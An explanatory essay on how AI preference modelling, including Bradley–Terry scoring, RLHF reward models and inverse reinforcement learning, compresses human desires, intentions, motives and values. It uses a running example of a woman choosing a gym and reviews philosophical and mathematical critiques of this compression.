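# Simplified representations of human intention in AI preference modelling

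## What an intention is and how AI systems represent it

Preference modelling is the part of AI research that builds systems to learn what people want. Developers collect choices between two answers, star ratings, clicks and written requests, and convert them into a score for each option, a list of numbers for each person, or a few lines of text about that person. Recommendation feeds rely on such records. Chat assistants partly rely on them too, since their makers use people's judgements of sample answers to shape how the assistant responds. The records usually leave out some of people's reasons for wanting things, and how much that matters depends on what is missing and how the record is used.

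Suppose Ruth types "find me a gym near my office" to an assistant, which receives only those seven words. Her doctor has warned her about her blood pressure, and a colleague she likes trains at a gym across the road from work. She worries about the cost. She would also like to be a person who exercises, which at present she isn't. The two candidates are gym A, where her colleague trains, at $70 a month, and gym B, twenty minutes' walk away, at $30.

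### Desire, preference, intention, motive and value

In everyday speech, "what Ruth wants" can refer to several different states of mind. The broadest is desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) introduces through its usual effects: someone who desires tea tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps coming back to it. The most widely held theory treats only the tendency to act as essential, while rival theories emphasise pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or a kind of learning. This dispute matters for systems that infer desires from behaviour. If desire is a tendency to act, Ruth's actions are fairly direct evidence of it, though a stronger desire can always stop her from acting on it. If it is a tendency to feel pleasure, she could long for exercise while her clicks showed almost no sign of it.

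A preference is a comparison, such as Ruth ranking A over B. The ranking doesn't include her reason, which can matter a good deal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to burn the wood, build with it or carve it. A bare ranking also omits how strong the preference is. Some philosophers therefore speak of partial preferences, one for each reason (A for company, B for cost), which combine into a total preference. Others think people construct a total preference when someone asks and supply the reasons afterwards. If they are right, fewer reasons precede a choice than Ruth's story suggests, and a record of the choice leaves out less.

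A stated preference is one a person expresses, while a revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but they still often infer preferences from choices.

An intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, and it guides later planning. The standard account comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) writes that "we are planning creatures" and that because we need to coordinate our plans, our intentions must be consistent in a way our desires need not be. In his example, he can rationally desire both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. On this account, even a person's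 strongest desire isn't an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention explains that an intention also resists reconsideration and leads a person to work out how to carry it out. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. For example, Ruth may have settled on joining a gym near work without having decided which one, or which days she'll go. If two gyms seem equally good to her, she can intend to join one without preferring it to the other.

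Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, describes a view of this kind as dominant among philosophers. Some opponents still hope to reduce intention to desires plus beliefs about how to satisfy them. For AI, the disagreement is about whether a sufficiently detailed record of desires and beliefs would already contain the intention. If Bratman is right, it would not, because Ruth could rank A and B identically whether she had decided to join a gym or was merely keen on gyms.

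Computer scientists took up the idea early. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted a specification for artificial agents and made explicit the conditions for giving up a goal. Wooldridge (1994), in *Cohen and Levesque*, explains their central concept, the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal when it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that the goal has been achieved or that it never will be. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of knowingly doing it. By this test, if Ruth finds a gym's sign-up page broken, she intends to join if she then looks for the phone number, but merely likes the idea if she gives up. She can intend to join without intending the side effects she foresees, such as being $70 a month poorer.

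The 1990 analysis allows intentions to depend on other beliefs and goals, which gives an agent more grounds for dropping them. Ruth may drop her plan when her blood pressure comes down if it depends on the doctor's warning, or when the colleague changes jobs if it depends on the colleague keeping her company.

Those background considerations are motives. A motive is a consideration that moves a person towards an option, close to what philosophers call a motivating reason, a reason for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who might introduce the same sugar tax either because it will reduce child obesity or because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Ruth's case is more complicated because one choice can have several motives, some of which pull in opposite directions.

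Ruth's wish to be a person who exercises is different again. Most evenings she would rather go home, and she wishes she felt otherwise. In a 1971 paper summarised in course notes from Pomona College, Harry Frankfurt called a desire to have some desire a second-order desire. He called it a second-order volition when the person wants that desire to move them to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug and takes it, but wants not to want it. An observer who recorded only the addict's choices would note a strong preference for the drug.

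A value is something a person thinks, on reflection, is worth wanting. Second-order desires are good evidence of a person's values, but not proof. The Pomona notes raise the questions of whether such desires are always what someone really wants, and why anyone should stop at the second order. Ruth's wish might be a considered view about how to live or something she absorbed from advertisements.

### What each kind of record contains

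Here is what six common kinds of record might hold of all this.

| Record | What it might contain for Ruth | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Click | She opened gym A's page | Whether interest, curiosity or a slip of the thumb took her there |
| Rating | Four stars for gym A after a trial visit | What earned the four and what lost the fifth |
| Pairwise choice | A over B | How strongly, and why |
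| User vector | A list of numbers that summarises her past behaviour | What any of the numbers stands for |
| Text profile | "Works downtown, wants to get fit, careful with money" | How those weigh against each other, and whatever she never mentioned |
| The request | "find me a gym near my office" | All four motives, and how near is near |

Only the request comes close to stating an intention, and people can ask someone to find a gym without meaning to join one. Listeners normally understand more from a sentence than its words state, and linguists call the study of this pragmatics. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of someone who yells "What are you doing?" at a person hammering nails into an expensive coffee table. The person yelling is also protesting and demanding a reason. From "near my office", a friend would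 probably gather that Ruth plans to go around working hours, but wouldn't learn about the doctor.

Behavioural records can mislead because they only stand in for preference. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) warn about developers who use page-viewing time or a closed tab as a proxy for preference without examining how the proxy behaves in its setting. Ruth, for example, might linger on gym B's page because she can't understand its prices.

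Choices also depend on the other options available. In an example from the *Preferences* entry, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were an orange there too. Her choices look inconsistent on their own but make sense to anyone who knows that she is polite.

A user vector is a list of numbers that the system assigns to a person. Each option has a matching list, and the system scores the option by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the first entry happens to correspond to closeness and the second to low price. If Ruth's vector is (2, 1), gym A's is (1, 0) and gym B's is (0, 1), A scores 2 and B scores 1. Real vectors have many more entries, all unlabelled.

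### How a system turns choices into scores

The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks A when offered both. The scores of the two options are r_A and r_B, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Ruth's scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, so the formula gives 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own.

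Developers apply this formula to chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant, and the one that deals most directly with preferences that are hard to put into words.

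A reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and an answer and outputs r. To fit it, developers run it on both answers in each comparison and compute a penalty:

log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

If the answer that the person chose scores 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Training changes the network's internal settings little by little to bring down the average penalty over the whole collection of comparisons. (Lambert and colleagues print the formula with the sign of the difference reversed, which would train the model to prefer the rejected answers. Their description of its purpose shows that this is a slip.)

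The procedure has no place to record the reason for a preference. Some developers start with more detailed data, such as scores from 1 to 5 or rankings of several answers, but often reduce it to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. Lambert and colleagues describe preference modelling as "at best compressing a multi-reward environment to a single function representation".

### Simplification, error and noise

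"Compressing" can be defined exactly by treating a record as the output of a mapping from a person's set of motives to a description. The mapping simplifies when it is many-to-one, meaning that at least two different sets of motives get the same description. For example, someone with the vector (1, 0), who cares about closeness and not at all about price, would score gym A at 1 and gym B at 0. The difference is 1, as it is for Ruth, so the formula predicts the same choices for both of them. Nobody could tell them apart using only the 0.73, even though their vectors differ.

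An error is a record that is false of the person. If Ruth's son borrowed her phone and opened a page about bodybuilding, the click in her history is an error, and deleting it fixes the problem. Noise is variation that reflects no lasting difference in what she wants, as when she happens to pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Collecting more data averages it out. Neither deleting records nor collecting more of the same data helps with simplification. After a thousand more choices between the same two gyms, Ruth and the other customer would be just as hard to tell apart, but a single choice between a cheap gym and an equally distant expensive one might distinguish them.

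In practice the three are easy to confuse. If a hundred people each waver between the gyms and pick A 73% of the time, fitting one pair of scores to their pooled choices gives a difference of about 1. The result is the same if 73 of them always pick A, for the company, and 27 always pick B, because they can't afford A. In the second case, the formula treats a disagreement about money as chance. Something like this may happen in real data. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agreed with people's judgements only about 60 to 75% of the time in the research they reviewed, and suggest that low accuracy could be hiding differences in context between users.

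To learn anything from Ruth's past, a system has to treat some different situations as the same. A record that preserved every difference between people and occasions would be useless for a new occasion, because nothing in it would match. Ruth may also be glad that the gym's booking software doesn't record her blood pressure. Every useful model simplifies human motives, so simplification is not in itself a fault. A useful criticism has to specify which difference the model leaves out and what somebody needed it for.

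Suppose a system has stored that Ruth wants a gym near her office, but not whether the doctor or the colleague matters more to her. The omission may make no difference to personalising a response, such as deciding which gym to list first, because gym A suits both motives. Predicting whether she will still be going in six months is harder without knowing her main motive, since the colleague might leave, and people quite often fail to do what they intend anyway. Interpreting her request can depend entirely on that motive. If gym A has a waiting list, she might welcome the suggestion of a swimming pool near her home if she is worried about her health, but it wouldn't help if she wanted company.

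Evidence about which losses matter comes from several fields that don't often cite each other. Philosophers have argued over what a ranking of options leaves out, and mathematicians have proved limits on recovering motives from behaviour. Psychologists have compared people's stated intentions with what they later did. Computer scientists have tested whether language models can identify the value behind a choice, how much a model of the individual improves responses, how closely a simulated person matches the real one, and how assistants interpret vague requests. Companies that run recommendation and advertising systems have tested simplified records on the public for years.

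## Philosophical arguments about what preferences leave out

Some critics think preference records have a more basic problem than missing data. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Alignment is the effort to get AI systems to act in line with what people value or intend. The paper calls the usual approach "preferentist" because developers treat preferences as an adequate record of values and satisfying those preferences as the system's job.

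Their objection has three main premises. The first is that preferences lack the content of the values behind them. The second is that using a single scale of utility (a score for how desirable an outcome is) means assuming that people can always weigh one value against another. The third is that AI researchers use the word "reward" for goals, desires, intentions and values alike, and so overlook the differences between them. They conclude that a learned score can guide a system with a narrow job, but that a general assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

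Preferentism has a respectable motive. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces preferentism to economists who treat the satisfaction of preferences as a proxy for welfare. On that view, Ruth's own rankings determine what is good for her, so nobody else has to decide. A system that works from preferences can help her even if she prefers gym B and would rather not say why.

### The reasons behind a ranking

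Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as "good" and "bad", from thick ones, such as "cruel" and "honest". Calling a remark bad only condemns it, while calling it cruel also describes it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class "preference" as an extremely thin concept. The same preference ordering could represent a tendency to choose one option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour.

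The missing content matters most when the options change. Suppose Ruth's colleague moves to a third gym. A system can't work out whether to suggest the new gym if it knows only that she chose A over B, but it can if it knows she chose A for her colleague's company. A preferentist can reply that the system could learn this from more of her choices, because a user vector can hold a weight for each feature of a gym, including whether the colleague goes there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this approach, but they doubt that every value works like a feature. To judge whether advice was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the recipient was trying to do and then whether the advice got them closer to it.

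That is a good argument against short lists of features, but a weaker one against reward models built on language models, which also use knowledge from outside the preference data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models learn the approximate meaning of many evaluative words from human text. A choice between two answers carries little information, but the network trained on it may already have learned roughly what cruelty is.

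*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes the argument further. (The two papers share two authors, Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, so they aren't fully independent.) It argues that both AI systems and the institutions around them should respond to what people value, and that preference models hinder this because they capture "the what of a choice, not the why". Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same record whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Someone may value health so that she can be there for her children, but a preference ordering can't represent that reason. In a dispute about free speech, one side may argue that it helps people find the truth and the other that some speech threatens people's safety, but a preference record shows only that the two groups rank the options differently.

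Economists know about this problem and have tried to fix it within their theory. Some exclude choices that people make because of addiction. Others "launder" preferences, which means correcting them for bias or missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that these repairs depend on judgements from outside the theory, since a preference ranking doesn't determine what counts as full information or as addiction. I think this reply is right when the aim is to benefit someone, but has less force when the aim is to predict what she will do, because a prediction should include the choices she makes because of addiction.

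They make a similar point about collecting preferences. A developer has to choose a few comparisons to ask about from infinitely many. To find out whether Ruth values integrity, a developer would ask her about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, and would only think of those questions by already knowing what integrity is. They conclude that eliciting preferences well requires a theory of value.

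This argument proves less than they claim. A developer does need some idea of which differences might matter to people, since nobody will discover that Ruth cares about company from questions that vary only the price. But a list of things that might matter is much less than a theory of what values are, and the developer can extend the list when predictions fail. The argument does show that preference data are not neutral.

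Edelman and colleagues don't think that writing values down in ordinary language is enough either. In their example, an assistant with the instruction "be helpful" gets a request from a student for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering, and the instruction doesn't say which. They propose "thick models of value", which would put limits on what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of limit:

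- A model can restrict what a value may be about, for instance by excluding things people want only as a means, such as wealth.
- It can require a link to real life, such as a norm that a community actually practises.
- It can test candidates for a basic kind of fitness. Honesty tends to be useful to many people in many situations, and a passing taste doesn't.
- It can require that a new value improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting something the old one overlooked.

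The best worked example is a study in which some of the same researchers used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model encouraged participants to reflect on what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Some who first favoured an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

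That is encouraging evidence that people will accept the procedure, but not that it recorded the values they already had. Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations with an AI make it hard to distinguish what people want from what they merely accepted when the model suggested it. An interview by a language model seems open to the same problem. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

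There is also a drawback for the people preferentism protects. Under the first of the four limits, Ruth's wish to be a person who exercises would probably count as a value, but her wish to save $40 a month would not, even though anyone helping her choose a gym needs to know about it. A thick model could help an assistant understand why she wants to exercise, but it would have to supplement her ordinary preferences rather than replace them.

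### Options that resist a ranking

The second premise concerns the scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask the reader to imagine choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person might prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. A scale can't represent this gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

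*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives a test for whether two options are equally good when neither seems better. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. They may taste equally good. You can check by adding enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely better. If the two desserts had been equally good, the improved pie would now taste better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither tastes better. In that case, the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since you have tasted both and the only question is how they taste to you.

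Chang explains this by saying that the two are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but differ in a way that favours neither. Choices between careers, such as philosophy and law, are often like this. Other philosophers accept that such cases exist but explain them differently. John Broome, for instance, thinks it may be indeterminate which option is better.

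Parity is easy to confuse with incommensurability, which in Chang's usage means only that two things have no common unit of measurement. Such things can still have an obvious order. A lifetime's achievement clearly contributes more to someone's life than a slice of pie, though no unit measures both contributions. The second premise therefore needs a small correction: a utility scale can represent values that lack a common unit as long as the person can rank every pair of options, but it fails if there are pairs she can't rank.

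The Bradley–Terry model does not avoid the problem, even though it uses probabilities and can treat a hard choice as a coin toss. Suppose Ruth picks gym A over gym B half the time, and still picks A half the time when B takes $3 off its monthly fee. Offered gym B at the two prices, she picks the lower one 95% of the time. The first result gives A and B the same score. The last puts discounted B about 3 points above ordinary B, and therefore above A, so the model predicts that she will choose discounted B over A 95% of the time, when she actually does so half the time. If the three comparisons come up equally often, the best-fitting scores predict 66% for each of the two 50% comparisons and 79% for the 95% one, and more data of the same kind would not correct these errors.

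The argument doesn't depend on Chang being right about parity, because the numbers would be the same if Ruth's difficulty were really indeterminacy. But it does assume that people have such patterns of choice. Li reports that in two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that incomplete preferences are real.

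Defenders of a complete ranking sometimes answer that gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose Ruth holds a discounted membership at gym B. She has no preference between that and A, so she agrees to swap. She has no preference between A and full-price B either, so she swaps again, and now she is paying $3 more for the gym she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, a rule Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from recent work in decision theory. To follow it, she has to remember what she gave up, but she doesn't have to rank everything. Even if gaps were irrational, a system that models people would still have to account for them.

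The scalar has a defect, but it can be repaired without abandoning preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several formal repairs, including a separate score for each value and a range of scores instead of a single number. With one score for company and another for cost, Ruth's choices make sense. Discounted B is better than ordinary B on cost and equal to it on company, while A is better than both on company and worse than both on cost. These are still preferences, but they are incomplete because they don't rank A against either version of B.

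Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which pursue several objectives in this way still cannot identify which options are incommensurable. One difficulty appears if Ruth can also choose a gym that costs $1 more than B and that three of her friends attend. B is cheaper and the new gym has better company, just as with A and B, but Ruth chooses the new gym without hesitating. An agent that had only the two scores, and no information about how she trades them off, would classify this easy choice as a hard one.

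A more direct repair is to let people report that they can't compare two answers, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They point out that developers usually make people pick one anyway. A rational person may then choose differently from one day to the next as the balance between her priorities shifts, and the system will wrongly treat this as carelessness. Their proposal seems to me the most practical in the debate, because it requires little more than adding a button.

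Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that if two options can't be compared, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong to flip a coin, but that doing so is never right when the options are on a par. A person can instead commit herself to one of them, so Chang concludes that a machine should recognise hard choices and hand them back to her. The interviewer in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) puts the case against ranking such options more strongly, saying that forcing a ranking already distorts what people value and that a system that acts on the distortion at scale is misaligned.

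The harm from forcing a ranking depends on how it is used. If an assistant is deciding which of two gyms to list first, a forced ranking does little harm, because the user will see both. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how it can lead to bad predictions. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, a utility model implies that she finds pie at least as good, and so predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet from then on. If the two were on a par, neither conclusion would follow. The damage is greatest when a system acts on its own ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that nudge people towards a career because it scores well, before those people have formed any preference about it.

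Goodman accepts that utility models may work well where people can compare options quantitatively, as with money, though he sees no obvious way to tell in advance when a hard choice will arise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is often reasonable for groceries, travel planning or maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Most gym searches are more like these tasks than like a hard choice such as whether to emigrate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that scores are compact, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons would take up an enormous amount of space and give little guidance about anything new.

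### One word for several states of mind

The third premise is about vocabulary, but it has practical consequences. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward for what it does in each situation, and learns to maximise the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found researchers using "reward" to mean how desirable something is in itself, a biological signal that drives learning, how useful a step is towards something else, or a goal. Some alignment papers also use a reward function to represent what a user intends. For decades, computer scientists have also represented goals as logical conditions and, following Bratman, intentions as partial plans.

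Part of the complaint concerns time. If Ruth has promised her colleague to come on Tuesday, going on Wednesday instead breaks the promise. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't reflect this unless the description of the situation mentions the promise. This is a fair warning to designers but not a deep objection, because they can add the promise to the description.

The confusion of intention with desire is harder to repair. Suppose an assistant is arranging Ruth's membership at a gym, which its reward function scores at 5, and a swimming pool then opens with a score of 5.1. An assistant that simply pursues the highest score would drop the gym. But if Ruth had decided on the gym, she would expect the assistant to carry on unless something important changed. A designer could add a penalty for changing course, and the behaviour might then look right, but the designer would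 have to guess the size of the penalty. It should depend on whether Ruth had made up her mind, which the score leaves out. This doesn't matter for a system that ranks two answers once, but it begins to matter when an assistant works on someone's behalf for days.

### How alignment papers treat values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common these assumptions are. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

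Smart and colleagues report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences to stand in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They classed 66% of the papers as having a thin conception of values and only 3% as having a thick one, with the rest unclear. They take the term "thick" from anthropology and use it for accounts that describe values within the life of a particular society, which is slightly different from its meaning when applied to concepts such as "cruel" and "honest".

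The last two figures are not very reliable. The two readers of a paper agreed on whether it was thin or thick only 52.8% of the time, and scored 0.24 on a standard measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on whether a paper defined values at all 75.1% of the time. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their own table average about 70%. They discuss the limits of the exercise and say they weren't trying to build an objective survey. Thick accounts are probably rare, as the 3% figure suggests, but I wouldn't rely on the 66%.

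The choice of starting papers also matters. All four are about learning from human feedback, and one has "human preferences" in its title, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and reward models. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximisation didn't surprise them. Alignment research that used other approaches, such as logic or law, was less likely to be included. The sample also stops in 2024, and Edelman and colleagues describe a more recent move towards written principles.

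A count of papers, even a perfect one, can show that a field has been careless about a central term and that many researchers moved from "values" to "preferences" without arguing for the step. That supports the philosophers' complaint about the field, but it doesn't show how the resulting systems behave. A team could write a thoughtful account of honesty and then train its model on bare pairs of answers, while a team that skipped the definition could produce a model that handles honesty rather well because its training data included millions of examples of people arguing about it.

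A missing definition is also not always an oversight. In one paper in the sample, a 2022 account of training GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI says that its method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". This modest claim doesn't need a theory of value to be true. Whether a model trained this way can tell a cruel answer from a merely blunt one is a separate question, to be answered by testing the model.

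## Mathematical results on inferring motives and acting on incomplete ones

Suppose a gym sells a basic membership and a premium one that includes a trainer. The basic membership is one unit better on cost and one unit worse for health than the premium one, a difference of (+1, −1). Person A gives cost a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1, so for A the basic membership scores higher by 2 − 1 = 1. Person B gives cost a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0, so for B it also scores higher by 1. The Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of choice, gives each person a 0.73 chance of choosing the basic membership.

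At another gym, the basic membership saves just as much money but is three units worse for health, a difference of (+1, −3). For A, it scores 1 lower than the alternative, and the probability of choosing it drops to 0.27. For B, the score difference is unchanged, so the probability stays at 0.73. Nobody could have predicted from the first gym's records, however many there were, that A and B would differ here.

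Choices at the first gym establish only that the weight on cost exceeds the weight on health by 1, which is true of (2, 1), (1, 0) and (101, 100). Choices at the other gym would have added a second equation, and the two equations together would have fixed both weights. In general, a system needs at least as many different comparisons as there are considerations, and the comparisons have to trade the considerations off at different rates. If every cheap gym in town were worse for health in the same proportion, no number of choices between gyms would reveal Ruth's weights. The system would also have to record health as a consideration.

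The formula can also give the same choice probabilities for someone who is torn and someone who doesn't care. Person C gives cost and health a weight of 5 each, and person D gives both a weight of 0. At the first gym, both memberships score the same for each person, so C and D each pick the basic membership half the time, even though C finds the decision agonising and D would rather not have to think about it. At the other gym, C picks the basic membership about once in 22,000 times, while D still picks it half the time.

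### Several priorities in one person

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) propose a model of choice that distinguishes people like C from people like D. They focus mainly on people who help design an automated rule, such as one for allocating donated kidneys. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities, each of which ranks the possible rules. When she compares two options, she adds up the support for each one separately instead of immediately subtracting one from the other. C has 5 units of support for each membership, and D has none for either.

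The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and the gap between them measures how clear the answer is. A person is indifferent if the sum falls below some threshold. She is conflicted if the sum is large enough but the gap is small in relation to it. (Flanigan and Si scale the weights to add up to 1, so in their terms D would be someone who cares only about things that the two memberships have in common.)

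The Bradley–Terry model represents a preference only by the gap between the two options' scores. Flanigan and Si prove that it and similar models are equivalent to theirs under two restrictions. First, both thresholds must be zero, so nobody is ever indifferent or conflicted and any hesitation is noise. Second, every priority must be "perfectly separable", meaning that judging one case by that priority never depends on what happens in other cases.

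Many ordinary priorities are not separable. Suppose someone has two goods to hand out to Ana and Ben and would like each of them to get one. In a pairwise question, she is asked only who should get the first good. Equality is a reason to give it to Ana if Ben will get the second good, and an equally strong reason to give it to Ben if Ana will. Because the question doesn't mention the second good, the two reasons cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that adding a priority of this kind to a person's priorities changes only how noisy her answers look, and that no learning method can recover it from questions of this form, even with unlimited data.

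The resulting mistakes can be large. Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and helping her family a weight of 0.1, and Ana is her sister. Since equality cancels out, the person's answers lean towards Ana every time. A system that fits a Bradley–Terry model will infer that she cares only about family and give Ana both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome scores 0.1, while one good each would have scored 0.95.

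Other priorities affect the person's answers, but the system misinterprets the effect. Suppose the person thinks Ana should get 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and judges an outcome by its squared distance from those shares. If Ben is getting the other good, giving this one to Ana rather than Ben reduces the squared distance by 0.70. If Ana is getting the other good, giving this one to Ben rather than Ana reduces it by 0.30. Someone who averages over the two possibilities will favour Ana for each good, and a system that treats each answer separately will again give her everything.

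The same problem arises outside questions of justice. If Ruth likes to swim one day and lift weights the next, her answer to "swimming or weights on Monday?" depends on what she'll do on Tuesday. Likewise, someone comparing two answers from a chat assistant can't easily show that she wants variety, or balance between two political parties, over a month of answers.

The theorem depends on how people fill in what the question leaves out. Flanigan and Si assume that a person treats all the ways of handling the other cases even-handedly, but real people probably guess. Someone who assumed that Ben would get the other good would firmly answer "Ana", and her answer would then carry some information about equality, mixed with her guess. The obvious repair is to put the missing facts into the question ("Ben already has one, so who gets the other?"). Flanigan and Si suggest going further by asking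 people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons only to work out the weights. They haven't yet tested this proposal on real people.

They also consider what people do when they are torn but have to answer anyway. They went back to interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision at least once, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

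Flanigan and Si tested how much damage forced answers do by simulating people choosing between candidates with five features, using 40 randomly drawn sets of weights. Whenever a simulated person was torn or indifferent, she tossed a coin, went by the most important priority that could settle the matter alone, or picked the candidate most like herself. The learning system assumed an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in every case.

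The weights it learned were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were much better, losing on average 0.5% of the available utility when people tossed coins, 1.1% when they went by their top priority and 2.6% when they favoured candidates like themselves. In the worst case, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39%. So a system trained on forced answers may usually pick a good option for someone while being quite wrong about what she cares about. Such errors are tolerable when the system is deciding what to list first, but not when it is interpreting what she meant.

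Using people's reports that they couldn't decide made the estimated weights much more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, a system that used these reports got the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, where the largest possible error is 2. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a system that forced an answer and 0.34 for one that threw away the undecided answers. The forced-answer system did worse even though the simulated people in that condition behaved exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. If C says "I can't decide" at the first gym, the system learns at once that the considerations nearly balance. A forced answer from C would be close to random, and the system would need many such answers to learn the same thing.

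These results support the "can't compare" button that Benavoli and colleagues proposed, with some reservations. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real people might press the button to save effort. The system also chose its questions cleverly, which may have made the reports more useful than usual. When indecision was extremely common, forcing an answer worked better, at least if people broke ties without bias. Separate buttons for "torn" and "don't mind" barely improved the learning. They could still be useful, because an assistant should probably hand a decision back to someone who is torn and make it for someone who doesn't mind.

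### The same behaviour from different wants

All these models assume that people tend to choose what their priorities favour. Economists and computer scientists make a similar assumption when they infer preferences from longer sequences of actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share a framework. Both model a person as maximising the total reward she expects over time, with later rewards discounted, and look for a reward function that would make her actions sensible. Both also face the problem that many reward functions fit the same actions equally well.

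Suppose a workout makes two people feel good the next day, and both count tomorrow's benefits at 90% of today's. One values only the workout itself, at 1 unit, while the other values only feeling good the next day, at 1.11 units. Since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1, they will go to the gym equally often, and an observer could not tell them apart from any record of their visits. But if a pill produced the same good feeling, the person who enjoys workouts would keep going and the other would stop. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that even an observer who knows exactly how someone plans can infer her rewards from her behaviour only up to shifts of this kind between an action and the situations it leads to.

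This is a problem for prediction only when conditions change. Rawat and Rust distinguish methods that summarise behaviour from methods that recover the preferences behind it. A summary is enough to predict behaviour under similar conditions, but predicting the response to an unprecedented change requires knowing the preferences. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate tax changes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

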